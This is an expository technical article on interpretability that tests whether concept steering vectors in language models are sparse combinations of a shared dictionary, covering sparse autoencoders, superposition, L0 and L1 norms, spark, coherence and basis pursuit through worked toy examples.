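# Sparse expansion of concept directions over a shared dictionary: the hypothesis, its tests and the L0 norm

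## Concept directions, dictionaries and sparse codes

The sparse expansion hypothesis concerns the internal workings of neural networks, especially large language models. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a concept in a network's output, such as French, politeness or refusal to answer, by adding a suitable vector to the numbers the network computes as it runs. According to the hypothesis, many of these vectors are each a combination of a few directions from one shared dictionary. The idea belongs to interpretability, the study of what trained networks represent and how they compute with it. It joins two lines of work in that field, building vectors that change a network's behaviour and breaking its internal states into sparse combinations of simpler parts.

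### Activations and editing vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation at that layer and position. Its dimension, d, is in the thousands in current language models. Because activations are vectors, one can average them, subtract them and add other vectors to them.

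An editing vector (most of the literature has "steering vector") is a vector that one adds to activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. The usual recipe is the difference of means, which *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes as the most widely used. Run the network on texts that show the concept and on texts that lack it, record the activations at one layer, and subtract:

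v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

The two sets can be small. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 synthetic texts of each kind. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) applies the vector v by rescaling it so that its length is a chosen multiple of the average length of the activations without the concept, then adding it at the same layer while the model generates text.

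A second method trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and takes its weights as the direction. Vision researchers have long used this method, and *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A classifier separates images that share a concept, such as stripes, from random images, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary is the "concept activation vector". *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists other methods, including subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's in a single pair and taking the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) of a collection of such differences.

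The two main methods can give different directions, even in a layer with d = 2. For example, a casual English prompt might have the activation (1, 1) and a formal one (3, 3), while their French translations have (3, 1) and (5, 3). The French mean is (4, 2) and the English mean is (2, 2), so the difference of means is v = (2, 0). Adding v to the casual English activation gives (3, 1), the casual French activation. The linear classifier that separates the same four points with the widest margin has the boundary x₁ − x₂ = 1. Its weights point along w = (1, −1), 45 degrees away from v.

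Either vector could be called the French direction. In this toy layer, formality moves an activation by (2, 2), and w is perpendicular to that, so w detects French regardless of formality. Along v the sets overlap, because formal English and casual French both have 3 as their first coordinate. But w is the worse vector to add. It equals (2, 0) minus half of (2, 2), so adding it introduces French but also subtracts half of the formality shift.

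Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, distinguish in general between a concept's representation vector, which its presence adds to the activation, and its probe vector, whose inner product with the activation recovers the concept's value. For clean recovery, each probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the *other* concepts, but it need not be parallel to its own. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a counterpart of the toy example in real networks, where activations overlap considerably along the difference-of-means line although a linear classifier separates them fairly well. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the difference of means coincides with a classical linear classifier, Fisher's discriminant, when both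 sets are Gaussian, in equal proportion, and have the same spread in every direction. In the toy example, all the spread within each language lies along one diagonal, and the two methods give different directions. A claim about what editing vectors are made of therefore has to specify how the vectors were computed.

### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

All these recipes assume that a concept has a direction. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) separates two assumptions behind this. The first is that a hyperplane can divide the activations of different concepts. The second is that the activations of one concept are similar enough for a single vector to capture most of its meaning. Researchers examine the second assumption much less often.

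The general form of the idea is the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the version that most later work cites. In this version, each property of the input that the network represents, called a feature, has its own direction in activation space. An activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. In the best-known example, which uses word embeddings (vectors that stand for single words), "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

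How much of the linear representation hypothesis is true depends on the version. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which all features have linear directions, from a weak one, on which some do. The strong version has counterexamples. Several language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and small recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, location in the network, feature and dataset. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that some authors use the hypothesis to mean only that features lie along one-dimensional directions, while others also require that features add and scale as vectors do. Expressing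 concept directions as sums of atoms requires the additive reading, but a hypothesis about many editing vectors can hold even if some features, such as weekdays, are arranged in a circle.

A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent far more concepts than its few thousand dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that it does this by storing concepts along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small network to pass five features of varying importance through a two-dimensional bottleneck. When the features were dense, meaning that most of them were present in most inputs, the network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, arranged in two pairs, with the features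 in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In a d-dimensional space, the number of directions that can all be nearly perpendicular to one another, with absolute cosines below a small fixed value, grows exponentially with d. Random directions are already close to perpendicular when d is large, since their cosines shrink in proportion to 1/√d (*SynthSAEBench*, 2026). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review the Welch bound, which implies that the largest absolute cosine among m directions in d dimensions is at least √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))). For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.015.

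Small overlaps between directions still add up when many concepts are present at once, so recovering the concepts depends on sparsity. Shi and colleagues consider three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with strengths that cannot be negative. If only one feature is present, with strength t, the inner products of the activation with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the feature exactly. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish it from an input with no features. Garg and colleagues compare how many dimensions suffice in general when at most k of m features are present together. On the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if any decoding method is allowed, but the requirement grows nearly with the square of k if a single inner product has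 to recover each feature. In both cases m enters only through a logarithm, so the number of dimensions needed depends mainly on how many features are present at the same time.

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) treats sparsity and linearity as separate hypotheses. The sparsity hypothesis is that a typical activation is approximately a combination of k feature vectors, with k much smaller than d.

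### Dictionaries and codes

Sparse coding, an older field that grew up around images and signals, supplies the vocabulary for such combinations. A dictionary is a set of m directions of unit length, usually with m greater than d, written side by side as the columns of a matrix D. Each column is an atom. A code is a list c of m coefficients, one for each atom, that combines the atoms into a given vector:

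x ≈ Dc = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₘaₘ

The support of the code is the set of atoms whose coefficients are not zero. The L0 norm of a code is the size of its support, or the number of non-zero coefficients, though it is not strictly a norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and most methods use it in place of L0 because it is easier to minimise. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. Applied to the remainder x − Dc, it measures how far the reconstruction Dc is from the vector x.

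The same toy layer has three atoms: (1, 0), which is the French direction, (0.71, 0.71), which is formality, and (0, 1). The difference of means (2, 0) has the code (2, 0, 0), with an L0 norm of 1. If the prompts were collected carelessly, so that all the French ones were formal and all the English ones casual, the difference of means becomes (5, 3) − (1, 1) = (4, 2). Its code is (2, 2.83, 0), with an L0 norm of 2 and an L1 norm of 4.83. Adding this vector to make a model write French will also make its writing formal.

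The vector (4, 2) is also four times the first atom plus twice the third, again with two non-zero coefficients. Any two of these atoms can produce any vector in the plane, so a support of two is uninformative when d is 2. With more atoms than dimensions, a vector always has many exact codes, and only a support far smaller than d is informative.

### Sparse autoencoders

The dictionary of a real network is unknown, so one has to learn it from activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs activations from a sparse code. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) sets out its equations, which amount to four steps.

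1. The encoder multiplies the activation x by an m × d matrix W and adds a bias b, which gives m numbers, Wx + b.
2. A non-linearity σ turns most of them into zeros. The result is the code z = σ(Wx + b), and each of its coordinates is a latent, paired with one atom.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + b′. The columns of D are the dictionary.
4. Training adjusts W, D and the biases over a large collection of activations so as to lower the loss ‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁, where the number λ sets the price of a less sparse code.

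The atoms keep unit length during training because the SAE could otherwise lower the L1 term by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the atoms, without making the code sparser. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) names ReLU and TopK as two popular choices for the non-linearity. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and relies on the L1 penalty for sparsity. TopK keeps exactly k latents active for each activation, which fixes the L0 norm at k.

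An SAE learns a dictionary and finds a code for any given vector. Classical sparse coding finds each code by solving a new optimisation problem, whereas an SAE's trained encoder produces the code in one pass. This saves a great deal of computation, but the encoder may miss the best code that the dictionary allows. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an approximation to sparse coding, with a shortfall (the amortisation gap) that disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

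The three directions at 120 degrees show where such a gap comes from. Suppose the encoder takes inner products with the atoms and applies a ReLU. For a vector equal to the first atom, it correctly returns (1, 0, 0). For the sum of the first two atoms, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so it returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the correct support but coefficients half as large as they should be. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this code, but the first would become (2, 0, 0). O'Neill and colleagues prove a more general result for dictionaries with more atoms than the space has dimensions. If inputs can combine two or more atoms, no encoder made of one linear map and one non-linearity finds every code correctly, even where compressed sensing theory guarantees that the correct code is recoverable. In their synthetic tests, typically with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions and 3 atoms active,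 more elaborate inference recovered the codes substantially better with little extra computation. One remedy is to keep the decoder of a trained SAE but replace its encoder with an optimisation that searches for a sparse code.

Separating the encoder from the dictionary matters for editing vectors. The encoder was trained on activations, but an editing vector is a difference of two averages, which is not an activation. The encoder may therefore produce a poor code for it even when a good code exists over the same atoms.

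### From activations to editing vectors

Sparse activations do not guarantee that a good code exists for a concept vector. If each activation is a sparse combination of atoms, a difference of means is D times the difference between two average codes, apart from the reconstruction error. An average over a hundred texts can have a non-zero coefficient on every atom that is active in any of them. If the two sets of texts differ only in the concept, most of these coefficients cancel and few remain. Otherwise the vector also includes whatever else distinguishes the sets, as the vector from the carelessly chosen French prompts included formality. Such side effects are familiar in practice. Hiramatsu and colleagues recall that a vector for happiness also made a model comply with harmful requests, and they ask whether an ordinary editing vector is a composite of parts that can be isolated and changed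 separately. Researchers often model activations as sparse sums of atoms, and the question here is whether the vectors that edit concepts are sparse over the same atoms.

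## What the sparse expansion hypothesis says

The sparse expansion hypothesis concerns one layer of one network and a family of editing vectors for that layer. It is true if there is a single dictionary D, with m atoms, such that every editing vector v in the family has a code c with

‖c‖₀ ≤ k  and  ‖v − Dc‖₂ ≤ ε‖v‖₂

where k is far below the dimension d and ε is well below 1. In words, at most k atoms rebuild each editing vector, and the part they miss is no longer than a share ε of the vector. The hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone fixes the family, the layer, m, k, ε and the signs that coefficients may take. Some choices make it true of any network at all.

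### The parts of the statement

The hypothesis fixes the dictionary before the editing vectors. If each vector could have its own dictionary, the hypothesis would hold for any vector, since one can rescale the vector to unit length and use it as an atom. Published definitions don't always fix the dictionary first. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* defines the linear representation hypothesis for a single activation, and the definition is met if some large dictionary of nearly perpendicular atoms gives that activation a sparse code. Every activation meets this definition, because one can rotate such a dictionary until an atom points along the activation. The definition can rule something out only when many activations have to share one dictionary D.

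The same definition requires k to be much smaller than the number of atoms, which is also a weaker condition than it looks. If 65,536 atoms span a space of 4,096 dimensions, every vector can be written exactly using at most 4,096 atoms, or about 6% of them. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing k with the dimension d.

The bound k applies to a vector's sparsest code. *Stochastic Greedy Algorithms For Multiple Measurement Vectors* (2017), a signal-processing paper, defines the L0 norm of a vector relative to a dictionary as the smallest number of nonzero coefficients in any code that reproduces the vector exactly. With a tolerance ε, codes that reproduce it to within ε also count. A long code from an SAE's encoder therefore does not refute the hypothesis, because a shorter one may exist.

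The error ε is relative to the length of v, but many experiments report the cosine between v and its reconstruction. If the coefficients are the best ones for the chosen atoms, the cosine is √(1 − ε²), so a cosine of 0.9 still means ε = 0.44, an error almost half as long as v.

The family has to include the recipe as well as the concepts, because some recipes produce vectors that need more atoms than others. In the toy layer of the previous section, the French difference of means is twice one atom, while the classifier's vector (1, −1) needs two atoms. In real layers, a classifier's vector can require subtracting small amounts of many atoms to avoid interfering directions, so the hypothesis is more plausible for differences of means than for classifiers' vectors.

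SAEs usually allow only non-negative coefficients, so their reconstructions fill a cone, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) puts it. A cone can contain v without containing −v, which is also an editing vector. It is the difference of means with the two sets of texts swapped, and adding it weakens the concept. In the toy layer, no non-negative code gives (−2, 0), because none of the three atoms has a negative coordinate. Allowing both signs is equivalent to adding each atom's opposite to the dictionary, which doubles its size from m to 2m and leaves k unchanged.

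Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, give evidence that editing vectors need both positive and negative coefficients. They studied seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The two prompts in each pair had the same multiple-choice question but different answers, only one of which showed the behaviour. They ran an SAE on both prompts and averaged the difference in each latent over all pairs. Of the 100 latents with the largest average differences in either direction, 44 to 58 had negative differences, depending on the behaviour. But signed codes are harder to interpret. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, they found two atoms with a cosine of −0.82, so subtracting one has much the same effect on the vector as adding the other.

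Finally, D is specific to one layer. Mayne and colleagues found steering for corrigibility most effective at layer 14. Later layers transform activations non-linearly, so a dictionary that works at layer 14 may not have a counterpart with the same k at layer 20.

### Trivial cases

In a layer of d dimensions, any d linearly independent directions can represent every vector exactly with k at most d. This holds even for the network's own neurons or d random directions. A result such as k = 1,500 in a layer of 2,304 dimensions is therefore almost no evidence for the hypothesis.

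At the other extreme, a dictionary that contains the editing vectors gives k = 1. Some useful methods build such dictionaries on purpose. *Concept Lancet* (2025), an image-editing method, computes concept vectors from a large collection of descriptions of visual concepts and uses them as atoms. *PaCE* (2024) does something similar for language models, with labelled concept directions as atoms. Both then decompose the representation of a particular input over these atoms, which is a nontrivial step. But each concept vector is trivially sparse because it is already an atom in the dictionary, so these methods are not evidence for the hypothesis.

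A dictionary can also reach k = 1 just by being large. In a plane, with sixteen atoms spaced evenly over half a circle, a multiple of one atom can approximate any vector with an error of at most a tenth of the vector's length. This works in any dimension d, but the number of atoms needed grows exponentially with d. If ε is 1 or more, the zero code is good enough, so k = 0.

The hypothesis therefore has content only if the family is much larger than m or the dictionary is fixed before the editing vectors are seen. If the atoms can be chosen afterwards, seven atoms are always enough for seven behaviours. Even with a fixed dictionary, k means little unless it is compared with the number of atoms that random vectors need to reach the same error.

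### Geometric, functional and mechanistic claims

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) observes that the linear representation hypothesis has come to cover several different findings: that linear methods can read concepts from activations, that adding vectors can change behaviour, and that activations decompose into mixtures of directions. The sparse expansion hypothesis should likewise be separated into three claims. The formal statement above makes only the geometric claim, that Dc lies close to v. The functional claim is that adding Dc changes the network's outputs in the same way as adding v. The mechanistic claim is that the network itself computes with the atoms.

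*Line of Sight* (2025) tests the geometric claim for a model that takes both images and text. It treats an SAE's decoder as a fixed dictionary and searches for a small combination of atoms with a high cosine to a given concept vector. It then uses the L0 norm of the combination's coefficients to measure how far the dictionary contains the vector.

A reconstruction Dc that is geometrically close to v does not necessarily have the same effect on the output. For small edits, adding v to the activation changes the output by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activation. Using Dc instead loses J(v − Dc) of that change. If J stretches v − Dc more than it stretches v, an error 20% as long as v can remove much more than 20% of the effect.

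The same effect does not guarantee a geometric fit either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) points out that adding any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 leaves the approximate output unchanged. If such vectors exist, infinitely many editing vectors have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath computed differences of means for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two language models, and added random unit vectors perpendicular to them. The outputs hardly changed. Averaged over traits, the standardised difference in trait scores was 0.12 in one model and 0.13 in the other, and they count anything below 0.2 as negligible. They also compared each difference of means with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the differences in effect stayed below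 0.27.

These experiments are less conclusive than the theory they illustrate. A perturbation of length one barely changes the direction of a much longer vector, and two edits can produce similar scores because both have little effect. The matrix J also varies from prompt to prompt, so v₀ has to be harmless for all of them. The theory still matters for choosing k, because a vector v with no short code may have the same effect as some v + v₀ that has one. The functional claim can therefore hold with a much smaller k than the geometric claim.

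*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) builds interventions from signed combinations of a few SAE atoms. It describes them as a test of whether a few dictionary directions can be useful, not as proof that one naturally active latent stands for one meaningful concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes how an intervention on a chosen subspace can mislead by activating a dormant parallel pathway that produces the desired behaviour. The behaviour then changes even though the subspace is not where the network normally represents the feature.

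The mechanistic claim can fail even when the codes are as short as possible. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives the example of a network in which one layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with one atom for each of the four combinations needs only one active atom per object, while a dictionary with one atom for each colour and each shape needs two. Training for sparsity therefore favours the four combinations, although the network computes with colours and shapes.

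*The features a model thinks in* gives a harder case, with a thousand animal directions in a fifty-dimensional subspace. Fifty attribute directions, such as size and furriness, span the same subspace. Some of the network's circuits read the animal directions and others read the attribute directions. If one dictionary contains all 1,050 directions, every editing vector for an animal or an attribute has k = 1, so the geometric and functional claims both hold perfectly. But an activation equals a sum over the animal directions and also equals a sum over the attribute directions, so adding both sums counts it twice. Therefore no code over the joint dictionary can have all the values that the circuits read as its coefficients.

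Some commenters on the post argued that an elephant direction that is only a sum of attributes is not a feature in its own right, and that a dictionary should contain only the attributes. The author answered that the elephant direction is special because particular circuits read it, and that a description of those circuits in terms of fifty attributes would be nearly unreadable. The disagreement is about what should count as a feature, so better reconstructions of editing vectors would not settle it.

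### From sparse activations to sparse editing vectors

The usual argument for the hypothesis is that activations are sparse over some dictionary and an editing vector is a difference of averaged activations, so the editing vector is sparse over the same dictionary. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) shows how to make such an argument checkable. It lists five assumptions that together imply that the image embeddings of CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one space, are sparse combinations of word embeddings. One can list the assumptions behind the argument about editing vectors in the same way.

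If each activation has a sparse code z and a reconstruction error r, the difference of means is

v = D(z̄₊ − z̄₋) + (r̄₊ − r̄₋)

where the bars are averages over the texts with the concept (+) and without it (−). This step is only algebra. The conclusion needs two further premises: that the difference of the mean codes has few non-zero coefficients, and that the difference of the mean errors is small compared with v.

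The first premise can fail because that difference can include every latent that is active in any of the activations. In the SAE that Mayne and colleagues used, an average of 173 of the 16,384 latents are active at a time, and they extracted their corrigibility vector from 580 activations (290 pairs of prompts). If every latent fired independently and equally often, only about 0.2% of them would never fire. Real latents fire at very unequal rates and the prompts resemble one another, so fewer latents fire in total. Their number could still easily exceed 2,304, the dimension of the layer, in which case an arbitrary basis would represent the vector with fewer nonzero coefficients.

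Most of these coefficients would be noise. If a latent has the same distribution in both sets, the difference between its two sample means, with n independent examples on each side, has a standard deviation of √(2/n) times the latent's own. This factor is 0.077 for the 340 pairs in the whole corrigibility dataset and 0.083 for the 290 pairs in the training portion. The difference is small but almost never exactly zero, so the latent adds one to the L0 norm.

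Pairing changes these figures. The two prompts in a pair share a question, so latents that track the question nearly cancel. Latents that track the answer letter cancel less completely. Each prompt ends in "(A)" or "(B)", and which letter goes with the behaviour is random, so the typical imbalance over 290 pairs is 1/√290, or about 6%. The vector therefore keeps about 6% of the strength of an "A" latent, although the letter has nothing to do with corrigibility.

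The formal statement includes ε because an exact count of non-zero coefficients is the wrong test of the hypothesis. On synthetic data with a known number of active features, Deng and colleagues found that the count of non-zero coefficients exceeded that number. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, assume that vectors from diverse datasets include noisy features, and keep only the latents that best discriminate between the two sets.

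The small coefficients can still add up to a large error. With n independent samples in each set, the noise in the difference of means has a length of about √(2/n) times the typical distance between an activation and the mean of its set. If the concept moves the mean by a quarter of that distance, then with 290 examples in each set the noise is a third as long as the real shift. This noise spreads over many directions, so no short code captures it, and ε would stay near 0.3 even if the concept itself were a single atom. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the shift would take about 3,200 examples in each set.

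Even without noise, the difference of mean codes is only one candidate expansion of the concept direction. In the coloured shapes example, suppose colour and shape add, and each activation has one active atom, for its combination. The difference between the red and blue means then uses all four atoms: half of each red atom minus half of each blue atom. The red square atom minus the blue square atom gives the same vector with only two. A long code produced by averaging is therefore not by itself evidence against the hypothesis, and short codes for activations don't establish it either.

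The premise about reconstruction errors is less obvious, because SAE errors that are small relative to activations can be large relative to the much shorter editing vectors. Mayne and colleagues found that all seven of their vectors were far shorter than typical activations at that layer. If v is a tenth as long as an activation and the SAE's error is 20% as long as the activation, the error is twice as long as v. Errors that are the same in both sets cancel, and random ones average out. But any part of the concept that the dictionary systematically misses remains in the difference in full.

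### Pairs that differ in few concepts

The argument does hold for suitable data. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) assume that an activation is a linear function of its concepts, Ac, where the columns of A are the concept directions and c lists the concepts' values. The difference between two activations is then A times the difference between their concepts, and every concept with the same value in both cancels. For example, they compare a pretty, pink, round, matte frame with an ugly, grey, round, metallic one. Only three of the five concepts in each description change. They use this sparsity to learn a dictionary from the differences.

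A difference of means averages many such pairs, so its exact support is at most the union of the concepts that change in any pair. This union can be large even when each pair is sparse. Suppose each of 290 pairs changes the target concept by one unit, and also changes two others, chosen at random from a thousand, by one unit up or down. About 440 of the thousand will change in at least one pair. But the target's coefficient in the average is 1, while most of the others have coefficients of about ±1/290. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the incidental changes have a combined length of about √(2/290), or 0.083, so one atom rebuilds the vector with an error of about 8%. Only a concept that also changed in the same direction throughout, like formality in the carelessly chosen French prompts, would add to k.

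The derivation therefore requires that few concepts change *consistently* between the two sets and that there are enough pairs for the other changes to average out. Researchers can arrange this when they write the prompts, or approximate it afterwards, as Hiramatsu and colleagues do by pairing each activation with its nearest neighbour from the other set.

Real pairs may not meet the condition. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures how well the differences from individual pairs align with the final editing vector, and finds that steering works better when they align more closely. It interprets low alignment as a sign that different pairs elicit different directions for the same behaviour, but incidental changes would lower alignment too. In the example with a thousand concepts, each pair's difference has a cosine of about 0.58 with the target direction,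 although the average is almost exactly one atom. With 99 incidental changes per pair, the cosine would fall to 0.1, and the remainder after 290 pairs would be more than half as long as the target's contribution. Collecting more pairs would help distinguish the two explanations, because incidental changes in the average shrink with the square root of the number of pairs, whereas multiple directions for the same behaviour all remain and each adds to k.

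## The L0 norm and what is used in its place

No known method can reliably minimise the L0 norm over a dictionary with thousands of atoms, so experiments use methods that minimise something else or search only some of the possible codes. These methods find the sparsest code only under some conditions, so the reported k depends partly on the method.

### Why the hypothesis counts atoms

Whoever applies an editing vector v chooses its length to set the strength of the edit. Doubling v should not change what it consists of, and it doesn't change the L0 norm of its code, because every coefficient doubles and the same ones remain non-zero. This also means that L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a vector must double its norm. The L1 norm does double. For the French code in the toy layer, (2, 0, 0), it would rise from 2 to 4.

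L0 also doesn't depend on the lengths of the atoms, but minimising L1 favours long ones, so SAE training keeps every atom at length one. Another remedy is to weight each coefficient by the length of its atom, as Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) describe in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, a review of the mathematics of sparse codes.

Dividing the L1 norm by the largest coefficient removes the effect of scale. If k coefficients are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. Deng and colleagues use a similar measure, the average L1 norm of the codes divided by their average largest coefficient. On synthetic data, their measure stayed close to the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. Unequal coefficients lower the ratio, so the code (10, 1, 1, 1) has a ratio of only 1.3 although it uses four atoms. If those atoms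 are perpendicular, the one with the largest coefficient rebuilds the vector by itself with an error of 17%, so the number of atoms required depends on the tolerance ε.

### The costs of counting

Adding even a millionth of an atom to a vector can raise the L0 norm of its code by one, and a small change in a random direction raises it far more. Bruckstein and colleagues note that the sparsest exact code of a typical vector has as many non-zero coefficients as the space has dimensions. A difference of means always contains some sampling noise, so in a layer with 2,304 dimensions, its sparsest exact code over almost any fixed dictionary has an L0 norm of 2,304, whatever the concept.

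Allowing an error ε lowers the count, but the support can remain unstable. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, note that finding sparse codes is generally unstable under noise. They prove stability when the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. Two similar atoms are enough to cause this instability. Mayne and colleagues found a pair with a cosine of −0.82, in which one atom can replace the other with an error of 57%. In a vector made of ten nearly perpendicular atoms of equal strength, replacing one with such a partner adds an error of only 18%. At ε = 0.2 both supports are acceptable, and a little noise can change which of them fits better.

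L0 also provides no useful gradient for gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. Reducing a coefficient from 2 to 1.9 leaves the count unchanged, so the derivative is zero everywhere except where a coefficient is zero, and there it doesn't exist. Minimizing L0 directly therefore requires a search over supports, but there are about 8 × 10⁶⁵ ways to choose 20 atoms from 16,384, far too many to test.

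Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding the sparsest code over an arbitrary dictionary is NP-hard. A fast method that always found it would also solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, points out that one usually decomposes many vectors over the same dictionary, so it is still reasonable to look for a fast method for a particular dictionary. The sparse expansion hypothesis fits this case because it uses one dictionary D for a whole family of editing vectors. Jokar and Pfetsch (2007), in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, search for the exact solution with branch-and-cut, which rules out large groups of candidates without testing each one.

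If a faster method finds a code that uses k atoms, the vector needs at most k atoms. Proving that it needs at least k requires ruling out every code that uses fewer.

### When a short code is the shortest

An exact code with few enough non-zero coefficients must be the sparsest one. The threshold depends on the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Donoho and Elad (2003) introduced the spark in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. Suppose two different codes c and c′ both reproduce v exactly. Then D(c − c′) = 0, so the atoms on which the codes differ are linearly dependent, and there are at least as many of them as the spark. Together the two codes must have at least that many non-zero coefficients. If c has fewer than half the spark, c′ has more than half, so c is the unique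 sparsest code.

In the toy layer, any two of the three atoms are linearly independent but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. The one-atom code for French uses fewer than half that many atoms, so it is certain to be the sparsest. The careless French vector (4, 2) needs two atoms, which is more than half of 3, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and it has two different two-atom codes.

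The spark is at most d + 1, and randomly drawn atoms reach this maximum with probability 1. If the atoms were random and d = 2,304, an exact code that used at most 1,152 of them would be the unique sparsest code. The spark of a learned dictionary is usually unknown, because computing it is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code.

The coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two atoms, is much easier to compute and gives a lower bound on the spark. Take any p dependent atoms and pick the one with the largest coefficient in the dependence. It equals a combination of the other p − 1, with no coefficient larger than 1 in absolute value. Its inner product with itself is 1, and the combination can supply at most (p − 1)μ, so p is at least 1 + 1/μ. It follows that an exact code is the unique sparsest one if

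‖c‖₀ < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

The SAE that Mayne and colleagues used has d = 2,304 and m = 16,384. The Welch bound puts the lowest possible coherence of such a dictionary at about 0.019, so the guarantee from this condition can cover at most 26 atoms. If the atoms were drawn at random, the largest cosine among their 134 million pairs would be about 0.12, and the guarantee would cover 4 atoms. A single pair with an absolute cosine of 0.82 reduces it to 1, regardless of the other pairs.

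These are worst-case guarantees, so they have to hold for every possible support, including those with the most similar atoms. A code that exceeds the limit may still be the sparsest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Minimising L1 instead

*Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) proposed the standard substitute, basis pursuit, which selects the code with the smallest L1 norm among all those that reproduce v exactly. Splitting every coefficient into a positive and a negative part turns this into a linear program, for which efficient solvers exist. One of the paper's examples had 212,992 variables, while the dictionary with 16,384 atoms would give 32,768.

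One can see L1 as a compromise between counting nonzero coefficients and keeping the problem easy to solve. The sum of the coefficients' absolute values, each raised to a power p, approaches the L0 norm as p goes to zero. For the code (2, 0.01), the sum is 2.01 at p = 1, 1.51 at p = 0.5 and 1.70 at p = 0.1, and it tends to 2, the number of nonzero coefficients. The problem is convex at p = 1, so every local minimum is global, but any p below 1 makes it non-convex, and a solver can then get stuck in a local minimum.

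Minimising the sum of squared coefficients is also a convex problem, but the solution is rarely sparse. Splitting a coefficient of 1 equally between two identical atoms halves the sum of squares and leaves the L1 norm unchanged, so minimising squares spreads the coefficients out. Chen and colleagues give an example of a signal made of a single atom, where the code with the smallest L2 norm uses many atoms.

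Basis pursuit finds the sparsest code whenever that code has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 atoms, the same limit as for uniqueness. Tropp gives a sharper condition that depends on the code's support. Each atom outside the support has a closest approximation by a combination of the support's atoms. If the absolute values of the coefficients in that combination sum to less than 1 for every outside atom, basis pursuit recovers the code, because one unit of an outside atom then replaces less than one unit of coefficients on the support, so using it can only raise the L1 norm.

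This condition limits the effect of one pair of very similar atoms. Suppose two atoms have a cosine of 0.82 and no other cosine exceeds 0.02. Basis pursuit then recovers every code of up to 25 atoms that uses neither of the two, and every code of up to 5 atoms that uses one or both. For the same dictionary, the coherence condition guarantees recovery only of codes with a single atom. Bruckstein and colleagues also describe the restricted isometry property, which replaced coherence as the main tool in this field and requires every small set of atoms to be close to perpendicular. The pair at 0.82 violates the usual form of this property too, so the property doesn't help here.

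Editing vectors contain noise, so experiments usually trade error against sparsity instead of demanding exact reconstruction. The lasso, as statisticians call it, minimises

½‖v − Dc‖₂² + λ‖c‖₁

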